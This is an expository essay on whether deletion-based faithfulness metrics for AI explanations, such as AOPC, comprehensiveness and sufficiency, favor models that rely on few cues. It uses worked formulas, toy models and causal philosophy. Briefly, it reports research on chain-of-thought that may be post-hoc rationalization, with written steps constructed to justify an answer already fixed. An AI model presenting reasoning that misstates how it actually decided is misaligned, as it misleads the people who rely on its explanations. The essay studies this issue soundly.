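# Do faithfulness metrics favor concentrated reasoning over holistic judgment?

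## What faithfulness tests measure, and the charge against them

In research on explaining AI models, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what a model did to reach its output. A modern model computes its answers from a very large number of learned weights, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. People who want to know why a model refused a loan or flagged a scan rely on a simpler account of the computation, which may be wrong. To check the account, researchers usually delete the parts it lists as important, or keep only those parts, then run the model again and measure how much the output changes.

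One charge against this method is that it favors models that rely on one or two cues, because deleting those cues changes the output in a large, clean way. When a model reaches a sound conclusion by weighing many cues, deleting a few may hardly change its output, which makes its explanations look unfaithful even where they are accurate.

People who rely on a model's explanations need faithfulness tests that work. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to see whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who uses one to find the irrelevant feature behind a model's mistake. An unfaithful explanation would mislead both of them. Accuracy can also be a legal requirement. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state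 its principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rule these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights words in a text to show what mattered to the model. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random content words. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the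 highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the explanation persuasive and assumes it gives the model's real reasons. Under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can also be plausible whether or not the model was correct.

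This means researchers cannot grade explanations by showing them to people. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. Researchers also cannot compare an explanation with the reasons a person would give, because a model's wrong answers need explaining as much as its right ones.

There is no ground-truth explanation to measure against, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score input features. These methods disagree a good deal. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Researchers can observe the model's behavior, so they intervene on the model and see how its behavior changes.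 They usually report the result as a number. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued for a graded scale rather than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and so leaves something out.

### Three kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Suppose a restaurant's software classifies the review "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" as negative. An attribution might give "rude" 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and the other words close to 0. Researchers often keep only the few highest-scoring words and call them the rationale.

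A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some task. For example, a phone keyboard might complete "Anna lent Tom her bike, so Tom thanked" with "Anna". A circuit explanation would name the few dozen components that find the right name and pass it along, and would leave out the rest of the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as non-negotiable that such an explanation track the computation the model actually uses, and adds that a circuit can do this and still be too large for anyone to understand.

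The third kind of explanation is one the model writes itself. Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) opens with a medical assistant that works through eleven steps. The patient is a 61-year-old man who had a heart catheterization two weeks earlier. He has mottled skin on his feet and an acute kidney injury, and a raised count of one type of white blood cell suggests an embolism or an allergy. The assistant concludes that the most likely diagnosis is cholesterol embolization syndrome. The steps read like a record of how it reached that diagnosis, but they may be what *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls post-hoc reasoning, in which a model constructs steps to rationalize an answer it had already fixed.

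### Removing and keeping

Researchers test all three in much the same way, with what is called a perturbation test. For an attribution, they delete the top-ranked words and measure the model's confidence in its original answer. For a circuit, they switch off a component or replace its activity, which they call ablation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a simple version for models that reason through a short series of hidden states instead of sentences. The researchers set one state to zero, leave everything else unchanged and read off the answer. For written reasoning, they delete a sentence and ask for the answer again, a method that *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) traces to work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023. Other perturbation tests add material instead of removing it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) lists several in which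 researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

Deleting a feature can mean blanking it, blurring it or replacing it with something likely, and Sarpong and Commey treat that choice as part of what the result means. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, warn that a sentence with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case the gaps themselves could change the output.

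Removing a part tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the output changes without it. Keeping only that part tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that the output stays the same with that part alone. For example, a toy model diagnoses an infection by giving one point each for fever, cough and known contact with an infected person. It makes the diagnosis at two points or more, and the patient has all three.

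| What the model sees | Points | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough and contact | 3 | Infection |
| Any two of them | 2 | Infection |
| Any one of them | 1 | None |
| None of them | 0 | None |

The diagnosis still holds when any one finding is removed, so no single finding is necessary, and no single finding is sufficient either. Any two findings together are sufficient, because they support the diagnosis on their own, and necessary, because the diagnosis fails without them. Necessity and sufficiency are therefore properties of sets of parts as well as of single parts, and the result of a test depends on how many parts the researcher removes at a time.

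For input features, the standard scores are comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's score when the top-ranked parts are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those parts are kept. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still measures faithfulness by omitting or keeping the most important portions of the input and counting how often the prediction changes. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight published criteria by what counts as success. Three require a large change when the important parts are disturbed. Another three require a strong score from the important parts alone, or a steady score when the rest is disturbed. The remaining two compare the attribution's numbers with the changes that follow, so a small change is not a fault if the attribution predicted one. The charge of bias is against the first six, which judge an attribution by the size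 of the effect.

For written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty define step necessity as the share of steps whose removal, one at a time, changes the answer, and step sufficiency as the share of steps that each recover the answer when shown alone. A low sufficiency score counts as good for both input features and written steps, but for opposite reasons. For input features, it means that the chosen words support the answer on their own. For written steps, it means that no single sentence can do so, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign that the model needs the whole chain. Researchers on written reasoning have reason to distrust a sentence that suffices alone, because it may simply state the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gives the degenerate case of a "chain" consisting only of such a sentence. The model can copy the answer from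 it, but the sentence doesn't show how the model got there.

### Concentrated and distributed computation

A computation is concentrated when one or a few parts carry most of the effect on the output, and distributed when many parts each carry a small or replaceable share. The difference is one of degree, and researchers can measure it. *FACE* (2025), a method that explains a network's decisions through recognizable concepts, uses the Gini index, which is high when a few concepts account for most of a prediction. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) measures the share of total necessity that falls on the top three steps of a written solution. That share was large on every dataset, though larger on school arithmetic problems than on harder mathematics and science.

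Concentration in this sense describes the model's computation, not the length of the explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats compactness, or how much mental effort an explanation takes to understand, as a separate property and notes that it often conflicts with faithfulness. An explanation that highlights five words is easy to understand, but it omits most of the computation if the model used fifty words.

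The idea of holistic judgment, in which a person weighs many cues together and no single cue is decisive, has a history in psychology. Egon Brunswik argued in the mid-twentieth century that people judge what they cannot observe directly from many imperfect cues, and that these cues can substitute for one another. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, imagine a tourist in Manhattan who has to guess the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist can count floors, compare a tower with its neighbors or think of a building back home. If another tower blocks the view, the tourist may rely on the usual height of buildings in that district instead. Animals also substitute one cue for another. The Brunswik Society (2025) quotes the example of pigeons, which steer by magnetic lines of force when cloud hides the sun. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied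 the framework to clinical judgment, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*.

The toy infection model is holistic in this way because fever and contact are enough for the diagnosis even without the cough. People do not always judge holistically. In a one-cue strategy that psychologists call "take-the-best", a person checks cues from the most reliable down and stops at the first that separates the options. In experiments that Scholten and colleagues cite, most participants used this strategy only under tight constraints, such as a cost for looking up each cue, and otherwise most weighed and summed the cues.

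A shortcut is a cue or rule that gives right answers on familiar data for the wrong reason and fails elsewhere. For example, a model might learn to diagnose an infection from a printed header because most of the infected patients in its training data came through one outbreak clinic whose notes carry that header. The model would do well at that hospital but badly at others. Its diagnosis would disappear if the header were deleted, but would remain if the header were the only text left.

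That shortcut is concentrated, but the definition does not require it. A model could pick up a hundred faint traces of the clinic's habits, in its abbreviations and turns of phrase, and be wrong in the same way. Basu and Chakraborty come close to defining a shortcut as reliance on one cue when they write of one model that it "shortcuts when a single cue suffices". If the word meant that, shortcuts would be concentrated by definition, and we would learn nothing about real models from the claim that they are.

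### The charge in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Faithfulness tests score the effect of removing or keeping a few parts.
2. Distributed computation shows small effects under such tests, even when the explanation of it is correct.
3. Shortcuts tend to be concentrated, and correct judgment tends to be distributed.
4. So models that use shortcuts score higher on faithfulness than models that judge correctly.
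5. Researchers decide which models to trust, and how to train them, by these scores.

Premise 2 challenges what Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the linearity assumption. They wrote that deletion tests on highlighted words assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, and they declined to endorse this assumption. Cues that can substitute for one another do not contribute independently, since how much the cough adds depends on whether the fever is present.

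Basu and Chakraborty tested Claude Opus 4.6-R on 486 medical questions and found that deleting any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. They take this to mean that the written steps are decorative and that the model probably took a shortcut to its answer. Someone who accepts premise 2 can reply that several findings pointed to the same diagnosis, so removing any one of them would not change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty concede that redundant lines of reasoning would look decorative on their test, but they argue that the lowest scores are too low for redundancy to explain.

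Premise 5 is about how people use faithfulness scores. Basu and Chakraborty say their test costs one or two dollars per model and task, and they propose requiring models to pass it before deployment. They also propose rewarding a model during training whenever removing a step changes its answer. *LIFT* (2025) also treats faithfulness as a training goal.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences for the charge. If shortcuts turn out to be as spread out as sound judgments, premise 3 is false, and the charge is only that the tests underrate all distributed computation, good or bad. If the tests do favor shortcuts but nobody acts on the scores, the problem affects only the research literature. Each premise is therefore tested separately below, starting with the arithmetic of deletion scores.

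## Concentration and deletion scores

Deletion scores for text come from earlier work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared three methods of making heatmaps, which color each part of a picture by its importance to a classifier. They divided each picture into small squares and replaced the squares with random pixels, starting with the one ranked highest in the heatmap. After each replacement they recorded how far the classifier's score for its original answer had fallen. They called the average drop over all the steps the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. The AOPC is large when the squares the classifier relies on are ranked highest, because the score then falls early.

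For a model f and an input x with N parts, the formula is

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i parts)], summed over i = 1, 2, …, N.

The "first i parts" are the first i in the ranking the researcher is testing. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) define the score this way in *Normalized AOPC*. Samek and colleagues also count the untouched picture as a step, so they divide by one more. They stopped after 100 squares, or about 16% of the picture.

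DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, introduced comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score for language models. Write m for the probability the model gives to its original answer and r for the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r alone).

Many attributions score every word instead of picking out a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. Edin and colleagues remove every word in the input, one at a time. Their comprehensiveness score is the AOPC when they remove the highest-ranked words first, and their sufficiency score is the AOPC when they start with the lowest-ranked. Removing the lowest-ranked words first leaves the top ones in place, so it is another way of keeping only the important words.

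### Two correct explanations with different scores

A faithfulness score ought to depend on the explanation. Edin and colleagues show that it also depends on the model, using two small models that take four yes/no features and add up fixed weights:

spread model = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

concentrated model = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 when all four features are present. Because the models only add, each feature contributes exactly its weight, so an attribution that lists the weights is correct. The table gives the total drop in output after each step as features are removed in this attribution's order.

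| Model and order of removal | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, most important first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Concentrated, most important first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Spread, least important first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Concentrated, least important first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

The concentrated model scores higher on comprehensiveness (0.90 against 0.75) and lower on sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50), so it looks more faithful on both metrics, even though neither explanation contains any error.

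The gap is large enough for a wrong explanation to score better than a right one. An attribution for the concentrated model that ranks x₄ first and x₃ second is wrong about the most important feature. Its comprehensiveness of 0.775 and sufficiency score of 0.475 are still both better than those of the perfect explanation of the spread model.

Also, the scores depend only on how an attribution ranks the features. For the spread model, an attribution of 0.97 to x₄, 0.02 to x₂, 0.01 to x₁ and nothing to x₃ would get the same 0.75 and 0.50 as the true weights. It ranks the features correctly but wrongly describes the model as relying on one feature.

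Edin and colleagues accept that people may want models that use few features, but they argue that researchers should measure this separately from faithfulness, with a statistic such as entropy.

### The general formula

Edin and colleagues' paper gives only examples, but a general rule follows from the definitions. It applies to any model that adds up N non-negative contributions that total 1. Here c₁ to c_N are the contributions from largest to smallest, and we assume the explanation ranks them correctly.

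When the most important feature goes first, c₁ is missing at all N steps, c₂ at N − 1 steps, and so on down to c_N, which is missing only at the last step. So

comprehensiveness = (1/N) × [N·c₁ + (N − 1)·c₂ + … + 1·c_N].

In the opposite order c₁ is missing only at the last step and c_N at every step:

sufficiency score = (1/N) × [1·c₁ + 2·c₂ + … + N·c_N].

Adding the two lines counts every contribution N + 1 times. The contributions total 1, so the sum of the scores is always 1 + 1/N. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

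(1/N) × [(N − 1)·c₁ + (N − 3)·c₂ + … − (N − 1)·c_N],

which is the Gini coefficient of the contributions. Economists use this coefficient to measure how unequal incomes are. For quantities that total 1, it is the difference between the two members of every pair, added up over all pairs and divided by N. It is 0 when all the contributions are equal and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/N, when one feature contributes everything. The bracket above is the same sum, because c₁ is the larger member of N − 1 pairs, while c₂ is the larger member of N − 2 pairs and the smaller member of one.

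With G for the Gini coefficient, the sum and the difference together give

comprehensiveness = 1/2 + 1/(2N) + G/2

sufficiency score = 1/2 + 1/(2N) − G/2.

In the spread model, the six pairwise differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.0, and dividing by 4 gives G = 0.25. In the concentrated model they add up to 2.2, so G = 0.55. The formula then gives a comprehensiveness of 0.625 + 0.125 = 0.75 for the spread model and 0.625 + 0.275 = 0.90 for the concentrated model, as in the table.

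So for additive models with perfect explanations, the number of features and the inequality among them completely determine both scores. Deletion scores do favor concentration in these models, whether or not the concentrated model's answers are right, because the formula doesn't take correctness into account.

### Baselines and text length

Researchers often compare an explanation with a random ranking, but for an additive model this does not remove the effect of concentration. The scores of any removal order and its reverse add up to 1 + 1/N, so a random order scores 1/2 + 1/(2N) on average. Subtracting that from comprehensiveness leaves G/2, half the Gini coefficient. Some researchers instead use the gap between the scores of an order and its reverse, which *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls symmetric relevance gain. For an additive model with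 the true ranking, that gap is G.

Samek and colleagues found that their heatmaps beat a random order by much less on two datasets of scenes than on a dataset of objects. They attributed this to the cluttered scenes, which "contain evidence almost everywhere in the image". The comparison is confounded because they used a different network for the object images, but the result is consistent with the formula, which predicts a smaller advantage wherever the evidence is spread out.

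The gap also depends on the length of the input. If each model's four features are placed in a 100-word text and the other 96 words contribute nothing, comprehensiveness becomes 0.990 for the spread model and 0.996 for the concentrated one, so the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.006. It shrinks because both models now rely on a small fraction of their input, and at most steps every word that matters has already been deleted. Averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% instead gives scores of 0.88 and 0.94. That gap is ten times as wide because those cuts give more weight to the first few words.

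A model that uses all 100 words equally does not benefit in this way. It scores 0.505 when words are deleted one at a time and about 0.17 on the five cuts. A model that relies on a single word scores 1 under both methods.

### Equal weights

The formula gives its worst scores to a model that weighs all features equally. With four features at 0.25 each, deleting them one by one in any order produces cumulative drops of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, so comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score are both 0.625. The true attribution, one that puts all the weight on x₁, and one made of random numbers all get these scores, so deletion in ranked order cannot distinguish a correct explanation of this model from a false one.

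Such models can predict well in practice. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, examined formulas whose weights had not been optimized, using predictions such as how well graduate students would do and whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic. The simplest formulas put the cues on a common scale and weighted them equally. They predicted better than the human judges in the same studies, and in some cases better than weights fitted by regression when both were applied to new people. This can happen because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample.

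An equal-weight formula can produce unequal contributions. For example, an applicant with superb grades and middling test scores gets more of the total from the grades. Exact ties therefore come mostly from yes/no cues that are all present, as in a checklist. But if an applicant is about equally strong on everything, the contributions are nearly tied. A sound judgment about that applicant will get deletion scores close to the worst the formula allows, with comprehensiveness near its minimum and the sufficiency score near its maximum.

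### Limits in trained models

Language models do more than add, so whether the best attainable score varies among them is a separate question. Edin and colleagues tested this on twelve publicly available models built on four older architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). Each model had been trained on one of five datasets. Yelp, IMDB and SST2 contain reviews to label positive or negative, AG-News contains news items to sort by topic, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences for which the model decides whether one follows from the other.

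For 339 very short Yelp reviews, with a median of five words, researchers tried every possible order of removing the words and recorded the highest and lowest AOPC, which are the limits for any explanation's score. The upper limit averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

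The experiment shows that the limits differ, but not that concentration is the reason. In an additive model, the best removal order must score at least half of the drop in confidence from removing every word. If the RoBERTa model were additive, an upper limit of 0.3 would mean that its confidence fell by at most about 0.6 when a review was completely blanked. A two-way classifier must still choose a class for a blank review, and that default will often match its original answer. The low limit could come from that default, from interactions between words, or from reliance on many words. Edin and colleagues show with two further toy models, built from AND and OR rules, that interactions alone can change the limits.

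Whatever the cause, raw scores can't safely be compared across models with different limits. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had made such comparisons. Some proposed self-explaining models or training methods meant to make models more interpretable, and others analyzed explanations in unfamiliar settings. Edin and colleagues question the studies' conclusions but did not rerun the experiments. A training method that made a model rely on fewer words could have raised its comprehensiveness score without improving the explanations, but checking this would require the limits for each study's models.

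### Normalizing the scores

The remedy in *Normalized AOPC* is to report where a score falls between the model's own limits. As the paper's algorithm computes it,

normalized AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

A normalized comprehensiveness of 1 means no other ranking could have scored higher on that model and input. The best value for sufficiency is 0.

This fixes the two-model example. The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for the spread model and 0.35 and 0.90 for the concentrated one. Both perfect explanations now get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency score of 0. The wrong explanation of the concentrated model originally scored 0.775, higher than the 0.75 for the spread model's perfect explanation. It now scores (0.775 − 0.35)/0.55, or about 0.77.

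Finding the limits takes a lot of computing. Twelve words can be arranged in about 479 million orders, so an exhaustive search is possible only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use a beam search. It starts with single words, keeps the few partial orders with the largest total drop so far, extends each by every remaining word, and repeats until every word has a place. A second run that keeps the smallest drops finds the lower limit. Keeping five orders at a time was enough for most datasets, and at that setting a 100-word text took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor. The AG-News models required keeping 1,000. Edin and colleagues suggest that some words in those texts matter only in combination, so a narrow search misses them.

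They ranked the models by faithfulness before and after normalization, and did the same for eight attribution methods within each model. The table gives the correlations between the two rankings for the longer texts. A correlation of 1 means the ranking stayed the same.

| Test data | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
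| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Rankings of attribution methods within a model hardly changed, so someone who only wants to know which method explains a given model best can keep using raw scores. Rankings of models changed more. On the three review datasets, comprehensiveness ranked the models in nearly the same order either way, and most of the reshuffling was in sufficiency. The low correlation for AG-News is weak evidence of reshuffling because only three of the twelve models were trained for that task, and with three models a single swapped pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33. The changes were larger on the short reviews. Edin and colleagues explain this by noting that longer texts contain more unused words, which fits the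 calculation with 96 idle words above.

The normalized score is undefined for an additive model with equal weights, which is also where the raw scores are least informative. The upper limit minus the lower limit is G for an additive model, and equal weights make G zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

When the weights are nearly equal, the normalized score is defined but unstable. With weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the limits are 0.6325 and 0.6175, only 0.015 apart. An attribution that swaps the first and last weights is off by 0.02 on two features and exactly right on the others, yet its normalized comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible, while the true weights get 1. The same error of 0.02 on any two weights of the concentrated model would not change its ranking, so its score would stay at 1. Errors of this size are easy to make, because several popular attribution methods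 estimate importance from random samples of deletions and give slightly different numbers on each run. The normalized score therefore still puts models that spread their reliance evenly at a disadvantage, because a small error in explaining such a model can lower the score from 1 to 0.

Another solution is to compare the attributions with the score drops themselves. To compute infidelity, one of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyze, the researcher repeatedly perturbs the input at random, adds up the attributions of the features that changed, and takes the squared difference between that total and the actual change in the model's score. Infidelity is the average of these squares, and lower is better. When the model is additive and the attributions are its true weights, the total always equals the change in score, so infidelity is 0 for the spread model, the concentrated model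 and the model with equal weights. It is above 0 for the attribution that exaggerated x₄ to 0.97.

Infidelity has worked less well in practice. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 measures to 13 explanation methods for models that read scanned documents in *DocXEval*. Nearly all the methods had almost the same infidelity score, and these scores did not correlate with the other faithfulness scores, so they judged the measure unsuitable for their setting. They used a version that adds noise to the input instead of deleting parts of it, so their result may not apply to deletion.

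### Raw scores since 2024

Normalization has not become routine. *DocXEval* subtracts the score of a random order from AOPC, but for an additive model the result still depends on concentration. Saifullah and colleagues avoid comparing models, however, by ranking the explanation methods separately for each model and dataset, because raw values vary in scale between setups. They also score sparseness separately, much as Edin and colleagues recommend.

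*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) reports raw AOPC computed on the logarithm of the model's probability. A drop can then be larger than 1, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. As a result, the ranges of two models' scores may be even less comparable.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether explanations become less faithful when engineers shrink a language model by removing attention layers, the parts that pass information between words. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on *Normalized AOPC*, removed up to 16 layers from each of five models and compared raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency before and after, on eight datasets. Comprehensiveness usually fell as they removed more layers, often while accuracy held steady. They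 conclude that the smaller models' explanations are less faithful.

The attributions agreed with words marked by human annotators about as well after the cuts as before. Tropeano and colleagues infer that shrinking a model mostly preserves the ranking of the important words but can change how much the model relies on them. If the smaller model does rely less on its top words, comprehensiveness will fall even for an attribution that ranks those words correctly. Normalized scores would help to distinguish this from a loss of accuracy in the attributions, but they would require a search for limits on top of experiments that already took more than 6,000 hours of processor time.

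Less concentration cannot fully explain the lower scores either. When Tropeano and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama-2, its accuracy on a set of yes/no questions barely changed, from 0.777 to 0.765, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.282 to 0.112 and the sufficiency score fell from 0.092 to 0.072. In an additive model, spreading the weights more evenly lowers comprehensiveness and raises the sufficiency score by the same amount. Both can fall only if the words add less confidence in total, and they suspect that lower confidence is part of the cause.

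The other possibility is that the words' effects do not add up independently. In an additive model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always rank two explanations in the same order, because any increase in one score is matched by an equal decrease in the other. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, in general, the two metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. This can happen only when the effect of removing one feature depends on which others are still present.

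## Redundancy and interaction

Suppose a court of eleven judges upholds a claim when at least six vote for it. One claim wins 11–0 and another 6–5. In a second court, eleven judges also vote, but only the presiding judge's vote counts. To find out whose votes produced each ruling, a researcher removes one vote at a time and checks whether the ruling changes.

Withdrawing any one vote from the 11–0 ruling leaves it standing, because ten remain. Withdrawing any one of the six votes in favor of the 6–5 ruling overturns it. At the neighboring court, only withdrawing the presiding judge's vote changes the ruling. The researcher therefore finds six causes for the 6–5 ruling, one for the neighboring court's ruling, and none for the 11–0 ruling, even though all eleven judges voted for it.

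When the ruling stays the same without one judge's vote, the other ten votes were enough to decide it, but the missing vote may still have contributed. Removing any one of the eleven votes gives the same result, so if that result proved that a vote did nothing, it would follow that no judge helped decide the case.

### Causes that make no difference

The researcher defines a cause as David Hume did in 1748, as something without which the effect would not have happened. The philosopher David Lewis developed this idea into a full theory in *Causation* (1973), but he rejected the step from "it would have happened anyway" to "this was not a cause". For Lewis, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Such dependence is enough for causation, but an event is also a cause if a chain of dependences leads from it to the effect.

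Lewis needed the chain to handle preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins, A and B, who take aim at a dictator. B sees A fire and holds back, and A's bullet kills the dictator. If A had not taken aim, B would have fired, so the death does not depend on A's aim. But the death does depend on A's bullet once it is in the air, because B has given up by then, and the bullet depends on A's aim. These two dependences form a chain from A's aim to the death, and no such chain runs from B's aim.

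Overdetermination is the symmetrical case, in which several causes are each enough to produce the effect and none preempts the others. Lewis set such cases aside, calling them "useless as test cases because I lack firm naive opinions about them". In *Causation as Influence* (2000) he added that someone who hesitates to call either factor a cause can still say that the combination is one. The 11–0 vote is overdetermined because any six of the votes are enough.

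Chains do not cover every case of preemption. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle shatters, so the shattering never depends on Suzy's rock alone. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis therefore also counts differences in when and how an effect happens. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a slightly different way. The equivalent for a model is to record how much its confidence changes as well as whether its answer changes. Lewis admitted that on this view almost everything makes some tiny difference (the gravity of a distant planet bends the path of Suzy's rock), so someone has to decide which differences are too small to count.

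The same paper describes a case where replacing a cause changes the outcome but removing it does not. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who obey the higher rank when orders conflict. The soldiers would still have advanced if either officer had kept silent. They would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!" instead, but the same change to the sergeant's order would have had no effect. Researchers who study neural networks can similarly set a neuron's activity to zero or replace it with activity from another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that results from the two methods disagreed completely for the same neurons.

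### Redundancy in neural networks

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that research on the insides of neural networks has inherited these problems, because its standard experiment is to change one component and watch the output. He imagines two neurons that feed a third. Either one alone drives the third neuron close to its maximum, and the two together drive it only slightly higher. A researcher who switches off one at a time sees little change and may conclude that neither matters.

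Mueller claims that simultaneous redundant causes, though rare in everyday life, are very common in neural networks. Many neurons in a layer act at once, and some are likely to have similar effects. Earlier studies found redundancy in trained networks, even for abstract matters such as grammatical agreement. Engineers can also delete much of a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance.

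Deleting parts of a model with little loss in performance is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, because the deleted parts may have done nothing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites a translation model that kept 92% of its performance with only 17% of its attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Comparing single removals with joint ones gives better evidence, since removing a whole group of unused parts should not reduce performance. In transformers that had learned a sorting task, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found a group of components whose removal one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1% each on average, while removing them all together reduced it by 43.8%. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that switching off a single unit barely changed a language model's predictions,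 and attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance" because training spreads each feature over many units.

Mueller cautions that, when he wrote, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He says causes in a network usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) has since reported results consistent with this, from models answering questions about pictures that conflict with what the models learned in training. Qwen-VL 7B has 21 attention heads that push the answer toward the learned knowledge. On 85.5% of the examples where removing the whole group flipped the answer, removing any single head did not. Yet removing one head still cut that answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points on the model's internal scale. In a smaller model, PaliGemma 3B, the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's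 effect.

So most of the heads in Qwen-VL would show up in a test that measures the lead but not in one that counts flipped answers. Likewise, each vote withdrawn from the unanimous court lowers the count by one, even though the ruling stands. This matters for the charge of bias because redundancy affects step necessity, which counts changed answers, more than comprehensiveness, which uses the model's confidence.

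Measuring a continuous quantity reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *TempShap* (2026), a method for explaining forecasts, includes an experiment with two equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the target. Removing one copy at a time credited the pair with only about half of what they were worth together, because the remaining copy compensated for the missing one.

Mueller's example of preemption is backup attention heads, which take over when a researcher switches off the main ones. He writes that removing one component at a time finds the main component but misses the backup. That is true if the backup restores only part of the lost performance. If it restores all of it, removing one component at a time misses both, just as the bottle still breaks when Suzy's rock is taken away.

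### Sharing out the credit

If removing judges one at a time gives all eleven a score of zero, attribution can be computed differently. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) define a part's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that part. After an 11–0 vote, five other judges would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each judge's responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, no other judge has to change sides, so k is 0 and each judge in the majority has a responsibility of 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

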